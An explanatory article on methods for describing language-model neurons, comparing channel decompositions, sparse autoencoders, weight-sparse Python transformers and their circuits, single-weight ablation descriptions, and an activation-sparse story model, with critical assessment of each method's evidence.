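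The channels of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B help explain its top contexts. One of these contexts is a condition in C, full of parentheses, comparison operators and minus signs. Another is a sentence about subtracting a number by adding its negative, and one of the neuron's input channels favours the tokens "negative" and "positive", so the neuron is probably responding to the minus signs rather than to comparisons or C code in general. The neuron also has strongly negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", which match channels for "until". On these phrases, it promotes words like "until" and "waiting".

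The search needs no corpus, so a corpus no longer determines which patterns the method can find. It still affects the wording of the descriptions, because a language model describes each channel using the channel's 50 strongest tokens together with its top-activating examples from 2 million tokens of text.

A language model compared merged channel descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with descriptions that Transluce, a research group, had written from top contexts. It chose the channel descriptions 63 to 69 per cent of the time on contexts ranked 100 to 500 by activation. Compared with descriptions that combined top contexts with promoted tokens, the channel descriptions did about equally well on the top 100 contexts and better on lower-ranked ones, as one would expect if channels reveal the weaker patterns.

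However, every context in the comparison activated the neuron, so the test couldn't penalise a description for being too broad. A description merged from dozens of parts could easily be too broad.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's gate weights. The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on the contexts matched to that channel and hardly changed on the others. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had matched each context to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, and removing a channel subtracts a multiple of that dot product.

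The method can find only features that correspond to tokens. It would probably miss a neuron that tracks how deeply an expression is nested, as one of Karpathy's memory cells does, because no token means "three brackets deep". It is also fairly slow. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 6.7 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so all 32 layers would take about 214 hours.

### Replacing the neuron with a learned direction

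If superposition is correct, the best unit to describe is the feature's direction, which usually runs across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to find these directions. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, write a layer's list of *n* activations, *x*, as a sum of *M* learned directions *dᵢ*, with *M* much larger than *n*:

$$x\approx x_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}).$$

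Here *x*₀ is a constant, and *fᵢ(x)* is the strength of feature *i*. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where *x̂* is the sum on the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

The formulas that recovered three features from two neurons have this form, with the weights (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and the constants 0, 0 and −1. The penalty explains why training might find them. When both neurons are at 1, the autoencoder can use either the assertion feature alone or the slice and connection features together. With directions of length 1, the penalty is 1.41 for the single feature and 2 for the pair.

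This approach has a strong case if superposition is widespread, because it is the only one discussed here designed to find the features themselves. A feature for slices would still have one description even if the model spread it over 30 neurons, none of which responded only to slices.

Autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very large autoencoder had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take an autoencoder with a billion features. Muhamed and colleagues instead continue training the autoencoder on a narrow subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from a general web corpus, and the retrained autoencoder covered more of the rare terms. The same method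 should work for a little-used programming library, whose functions a general autoencoder would probably miss.

The learned features still need descriptions, and researchers usually write them from top contexts, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out. A feature's top contexts can depend on the corpus, just as a neuron's can. Some features are considered "dead" because nothing in the corpus activates them, though other inputs may. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those from feed-forward layers. Often a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough to activate a feature.

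Learned features do not always describe a neuron better, either. Avrahamy and colleagues compared their channels with the autoencoder features that best matched each neuron's weights, measuring how often text written to fit a description activated the neuron more than other text did. The rate was 46 to 71 per cent for channels and 33 to 49 per cent for autoencoder features. But the comparison favoured the channels, because the autoencoders had been trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose a neuron's weights.

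### The case for keeping neurons

Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford University, argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features were unfair because they used the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output to represent the neurons. Each of those numbers is a sum over all the layer's neurons. The neurons' own activations are a better choice because *f* acts on each one separately.

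Their test was Llama 3.1 8B's choice between a singular and a plural verb after openings such as "The athlete that the managers". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. If *m* is the model's preference for the right verb form, the share of it that a set of units *C* preserves is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\varnothing)},$$

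where *m*(∅) is the preference with every unit fixed at its average. A good set scores close to 1, and fixing that set alone should bring the score close to 0.

Reaching the same result took about 100 times fewer units with neuron activations than with the layer's output numbers. Autoencoder features still did slightly better than neurons under a standard method for estimating effects. A newer method, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the sentence at hand, removed that difference and shrank the set to the 200 or so neurons mentioned earlier. The final test always used the original model, so the approximation could affect only which units the researchers picked.

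Neurons also have practical advantages over autoencoder features. They are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the model's activations and always leaves an error that its features don't describe. An autoencoder can also split one concept among several features, or learn a specific feature that replaces a general one in some contexts. For example, a "colon" feature might not fire on the colons in array slices because a "slice" feature fires there instead. Autoencoders also require additional training for each model, which takes a lot of compute when studying many checkpoints from one training run.

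The reply is persuasive for explaining one behaviour at a time. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and database queries causes no confusion in a study of verbs, because the test sentences contain no queries. The neuron's overall list of top contexts could still mislead, since it might show only the queries. It would be better to rank contexts within the task. For a neuron that helps choose between `]` and `)`, that means ranking only the positions where a closing bracket comes next.

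These experiments used short English sentences built from templates. Code has similar tasks with clear right answers, such as closing the correct bracket, but the result for verbs doesn't show that neurons would match learned features on those tasks.

### An early attempt to train more readable neurons

The methods so far take the model as it is. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tried changing the model instead, by replacing the function *f* with what they called a softmax linear unit. If *zᵢ* is a neuron's input, its activation becomes

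$$a_i=z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Each neuron's activation now depends on the inputs to the other neurons in the layer. In a layer of four, a neuron with an input of 4 has an activation of about 3.8 if the other inputs are 0, but only 1 if they are also 4. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore weakens it, which favours using few neurons per feature during training.

More neurons seemed to respond to something recognisable, with little loss of performance. But the researchers also saw signs that the change made some features easier to read by hiding others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, concluded that building models whose neurons each have one meaning "has proven challenging" and might be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power, since superposition lets a model represent more concepts with the same computing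 power.

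## Python models trained with most weights at zero (2025–2026)

Anthropic's softmax linear unit discouraged a model from spreading one feature over many neurons. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported a stricter method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers only on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, which removes nearly all the connections between neurons. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

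When most of a model's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use many of the model's few connections, so training should tend to keep each concept in a few neurons. If it does, these neurons should be easier to describe than those of CodeGen or PolyCoder.

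Two versions of GPT-4 generated the 35 billion tokens of training code, of which 10 billion were deliberately simple and repetitive. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training. It also zeroed about three quarters of the activations, keeping those furthest from zero, including strongly negative ones.

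### Twenty choices between two tokens

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it follows a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the model's smallest circuit, the smallest group of neurons and channels that can do the task while everything else stays fixed at its average activation. A program learned which parts could be fixed this way without raising the task loss above a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

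The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss on Python. When the researchers fixed only the circuit's activations at their average values and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed.

These tasks are very easy, though, and most depend on one or two earlier tokens. The researchers worked out only three of the circuits in detail. They picked those three because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

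### How the model closes a string

The string circuit uses two neurons in the first feed-forward layer and one attention head much later in the network. The head, one unit of an attention block, computes a key *k* and a value *v* at each earlier token *j* and a query *q* at the current token, and outputs a weighted average of the values. In this circuit each of these is a single number, so the output is

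$$\sum_j \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q k_m}}\,v_j.$$

The model closes a string in three steps:

1. One neuron detects an opening quote. It is positive on both `("` and `('`, each of which is a single token.
2. The other neuron identifies the type of quote. It is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
3. At the end of the string, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's signal as the value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type forward.

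In an invented example, *q* is 1 and the key is 6 on the opening quote and 0 on the four other tokens. The opening quote then gets 99 per cent of the attention weight. If its value is +2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the output is +1.98 or −1.98, and the rest of the model can use the sign to determine which quote to write.

The four components (two neurons, one key channel and one value channel) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Someone could plausibly trace a component with so few connections without knowing the task in advance. By comparison, a single neuron in CodeGen-Mono has 2,560 input weights and as many output weights.

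The quote-type neuron is another case where it helps to rank both ends of the activation range. Its highest activations would all fall on `("`, so a reader who saw only those would probably label it "opening double quote" and miss half of what it does.

### Checking nodes outside the task

A neuron can have one clear role in a task and another elsewhere in Python, so Gao and colleagues also looked at activations across the whole training distribution. Their display shows passages from several points in a node's range, from the lowest 0.1 per cent to the highest. (A node is a neuron or a channel at one point in the network.)

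The clearest example is the residual channel that the string-closing head writes to. On ordinary training code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. It behaves much like the recurrent quote-tracking cells of 2015, except that its sign also indicates the type of quote. The researchers say they cherry-picked this node and that only some of the nodes they checked had exactly one meaning.

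They also removed inactive residual channels and displayed several of the rest, chosen at random, at the 5th and 95th percentiles of their activations. Only one token in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile. They call these channels "somewhat interpretable", which seems fair.

The 5th and 95th percentiles are a poor choice for a model whose activations are mostly zero. If a channel is active on only 1 per cent of tokens, both percentiles are zero, and the passages shown are arbitrary. This seems to have happened in the published examples. Two channels have an activation of exactly 0 at one of the percentiles, and both displays show the same code fragments, including one about scores and one about a search algorithm. Sampling from the tokens on which the channel is active would avoid the problem.

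### Nesting depth and the size of an activation

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. This requires some measure of nesting depth, because detecting a list doesn't distinguish the two cases.

According to Gao and colleagues, an attention channel first detects each `[`. Its attention head weights all the tokens so far about equally, so it outputs the detector's average over them. The head writes this average to residual channel 1249, where a larger value means a more deeply nested list. A second head acts as a threshold and promotes `]]` only when the value is high enough.

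An average is an unreliable way to count, because it also depends on how many tokens there are. In this invented example the detector is 1 on every `[` and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Code so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
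| flat list after a comment with three stray `[` | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

The researchers predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The error on long lists occurred in the full model as well as the isolated circuit, and it closely tracked the activation of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few descriptions of neurons have led to such specific predictions about a model's errors.

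A list of top-activating contexts would have been much less informative. The average is highest when many of a small number of tokens are open brackets, such as at the start of a file that begins with `[[[`, so a reader would reasonably write "deeply nested lists". That description omits the lower value that represents a flat list and the way the activation fades as a list gets longer. A display of 24 tokens around the peak would also hide that the average covers the whole context.

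The researchers replaced each node in a circuit with a two-valued switch to find out how often the size of an activation matters. The circuits still worked on many tasks, although the results were noisy. The bracket circuit contains a node with three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. A description of such a node needs to cover what each value means as well as when the node is active.

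The explanation of the bracket circuit is also less complete than the one for strings. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. Gao and colleagues removed parts they considered redundant and rescaled others to compensate, and they warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

### Neuron 5502 on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI to publish a page for every feed-forward neuron in one of the Python models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in their announcement, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that positive and negative activations both carry meaning in this model. The site therefore shows each neuron's most positive and most negative activations side by side and has a language model describe each set separately. For example, one neuron's most negative activations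 fall on the function `sorted`, and its most positive ones fall on the keyword `for`.

The page for neuron 5502 in layer 6 gives these two descriptions:

| End of the range | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| negative | "maximum of list elements" | none |
| positive | "numbers in assignment or canvas dimensions" | none |

One description links the neuron to finding the largest element of a list and the other to the size of a canvas, which seem unrelated. Both may be right, or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small model that wrote them, may have described a coincidence in a few examples.

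Little else on the page helps settle the question. It lists the tokens that the neuron most promotes and suppresses, but the strongest effects are only −0.03 and 0.02, and tokens such as "second", "other" and "ec" don't suggest either description. Neuronpedia gives the neuron's density as 99.962 per cent. If density means the share of tokens with non-zero activation, the neuron was inactive on only about 1,600 of the 4.2 million tokens searched, and two phrases about its extreme activations can't explain its activity on the rest.

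A quick test would be to compare its activations on `max(scores)`, `min(scores)`, `width = 640` and `name = "canvas"`. The precision and recall tests that Huang and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL would be more reliable. Lin and colleagues warn that the work has "not yet been fully validated" and advise caution before using it for research.

The choice of corpus had a large effect on these pages. Existing Python collections contain many names and strings that the model never saw in training, and the top contexts drawn from them were uninterpretable. The site therefore uses a simplified collection, with the unfamiliar strings replaced. It also uses new instructions for the describing model, because the usual ones produced labels like "snippets of code".

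Simplifying the code made the contexts more readable but also introduced a new pattern. Many of the examples shown beside recent descriptions contain the string `'str'`, apparently the placeholder that replaced the original text. Neuronpedia's recent results include a channel described as "`__init__` method arguments `'str'`". The describing model seems to have treated the placeholder as part of what the channel responds to. Replacing each piece of text with a different familiar word would make this less likely.

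### Ranking contexts by the effect of one weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, rank contexts by how much an ablation changes the prediction rather than by activation. They also study single nonzero weights, which are smaller units than neurons.

Their procedure, published in July 2026, sets one weight to zero and runs both the original and the changed model over a corpus. It measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ at every token. It then shows Gemini 3 Flash the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total difference, with eight tokens on either side of each. Gemini writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict from the tokens whether the weight matters at a given position.

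To score a function *f*, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where *f* is true, and then everywhere except where *f* is false. Call the average loss in these two cases CE_f and CE_¬f. If CE₀ is the loss of the intact model and ΔCE is the change in loss from removing the weight everywhere, then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}.$$

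For a good function *f*, restoring the weight where *f* is true repairs nearly all the damage (recovery near 1), and restoring it elsewhere repairs almost none (inverse near 0). The function's score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

For one weight in layer 6 of the Python model, a function that returns true if the token is `import` or `from` accounts for the weight's full effect on average loss. Removing the weight everywhere changed the average loss by only 0.00042. Restoring it at those two keywords undid the whole change, while restoring it at all other tokens undid none of it.

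The score is good at detecting functions that are too narrow. If `import` accounted for 60 per cent of that weight's effect, a function that tested only for `import` would have a recovery of about 0.6 and fail. The score is much worse at detecting functions that are too broad. If the weight has no effect on commas, restoring it there changes nothing, so a function that also returned true on every comma would score just as well.

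The inverse was meant to help guard against overly broad descriptions, but it adds little if the effects at different positions add up, because 1 − inverse then equals recovery. The main protection against breadth is a generous limit: a function may be true at no more than half of all positions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim calculate that a random function true at half of the positions would score about 0.5, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a pass, but a description that passes can still be far broader than it needs to be.

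### How many weights passed

The researchers wrote each function using one slice of text and tested it on others. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, a weight's average score over ten new slices had to reach the threshold and be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
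|---|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| story model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| story model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times higher than the dense model's. The Python model had no dense counterpart in the study, so some of its lead may come from Python's many keywords, which a short function can recognise.

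The abstract of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reports that 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse model's weights have a single short description of when they matter, but no column of results has that range. The introduction gives 20 to 30 per cent for weights with a large effect on the loss, and the results section describes about a quarter of those weights as robustly interpretable. The abstract's range probably also refers to these more influential weights or comes from a different version of the analysis. For all nonzero weights, the figures to use are 15.0 and 9.6 per cent.

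Even the Python model's fall from 35.3 to 15.0 per cent is hard to interpret, because the two columns may describe different samples. The reported standard errors are 3.9 and 1.7 points. If these are ordinary standard errors for a percentage, the first figure comes from about 150 weights and the second from about 440.

The paper also concludes that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation, but this counts the weights that are exactly zero, which make up about 99 per cent of the Python model and need no explaining. A conference listing for the same work has a bolder title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which is too strong given a robust rate of 15 per cent.

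The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Across the four tested, the share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points, though sparse models always had higher rates than dense ones. The low rates for dense models don't show that their neurons are uninterpretable. A dense model has so many weights that removing one barely changes its predictions, so the procedure has very little signal to use.

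### The weights behind a digit neuron

Neuron 1863 in the Python model fires mainly on numbers, and someone reading its top-activating contexts would probably label it "digits". It has only nine nonzero input weights, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe every one. Some matter on one-digit numbers, some on two-digit or three-digit numbers, and others on numbers in general. The label "digits" is correct, but it covers several more specific inputs that the activation alone doesn't separate.

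The nine descriptions vary in reliability. Some of the weights had so little effect on the loss that their scores were mostly numerical noise. Results were also mixed for two quotation-mark neurons, 863 and 2790. One input weight to neuron 863 scored 0.99 and another 0.00, so a neuron with an obvious role can still have inputs that nobody has managed to describe.

Sometimes the functions can't express the pattern. For example, one weight in a string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function that could look only at the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. With the eight previous tokens available, the best score was 0.83. Most of Gemini's functions tested a single token, and none tracked whether a string was still open. A parser could supply that information for Python, so the robust rate of 15 per cent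 may well be an underestimate.

These descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it contributes. For the `import` weight, someone would still need to find out which predictions it changes.

### Are the circuits faithful?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main 2025 results but presented evidence that the isolated circuits don't reflect the complete model's "true computations". Drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and also trained the pair of story models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later used.

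A readable circuit could still be wrong. The pruning program looks for any small set of parts that does the task, and the usual search tries 256 settings for each model and task. Fixing thousands of other activations at their averages can put the remaining parts into a state that never occurs in the complete model. If the two possible answers happen to be distinguishable in that state, the program will find a circuit that solves the task differently from the complete model.

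Gao and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly, but they had already conceded part of the objection in their paper. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other training code, not just its average. This test was much harder to pass in early experiments. They defend using averages by arguing that an unnatural state should damage a circuit far more often than it helps. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but less so for one found by a program searching for the best performance.

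Their reverse test also shows only that the complete model needs the parts in the circuit. Those parts could still be doing something different in the complete model from what they do when the circuit runs alone.

The best evidence for the bracket explanation is the error on long lists, which the researchers predicted from the circuit and then found in the complete model. Dense models make the same error, so it can't prove that this exact circuit is responsible. But the error closely matches the activation of channel 1249, which is fairly specific evidence that the channel does what they say. I would trust this explanation more than a circuit that has only passed the pruning test. The other 17 circuits have not been examined in detail.

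### The cost, and a link to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when the few nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

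The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a "terrible cost" of an approach whose main advantage is that it leaves no interference weights. Interference weights connect unrelated features, and a dense model has them only because its features overlap.

One way around the cost is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. The OpenAI researchers trained a four-layer sparse model together with small layers, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of a dense model and back. One channel in the sparse model encodes the type of quote. The researchers changed it from "double" to "single" and passed the change through a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in small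 models, so the results are encouraging but preliminary.

### A sparse model trained on children's stories

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) describes a testbed model that limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights. It isn't a code model, because it was trained on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-4. It has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only the 8 most active neurons in a layer can fire on any token.

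The researchers picked 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o mini described each one from its top-activating contexts and then used the description to decide which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 8 active neurons per layer | 86.6% |
| dense, same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| dense, same loss | 60.5% |

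Random sampling and new examples make this better evidence than a handful of chosen neurons. The test is still fairly easy, because the active examples favoured strong activations and the inactive ones didn't have to resemble them. If a neuron fires on "loud noise", for example, most inactive examples won't mention sound, so even the broader description "sounds" would do well.

The researchers also read text on which 20 random neurons fired at their peak, at about half of it and at about a tenth. They report that every neuron responds to a specific concept, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. The text at the lower levels fits these concepts less closely. For example, one neuron peaks on the colon or dash in phrases like "something they had never seen before:", just before the surprise. At half the peak it fires mostly on the word "a", usually with something surprising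 nearby. At a tenth it fires on "that", "it" and "in", often with nothing surprising nearby.

A second experiment helps explain why dense neurons are harder to read. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer with eight times as many. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed words for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Superposition predicts this mixing, although an ordinary dense model learns from text rather than by copying a sparse one. Repeating the experiment with a layer trained on Python would show which code patterns tend to share a neuron.
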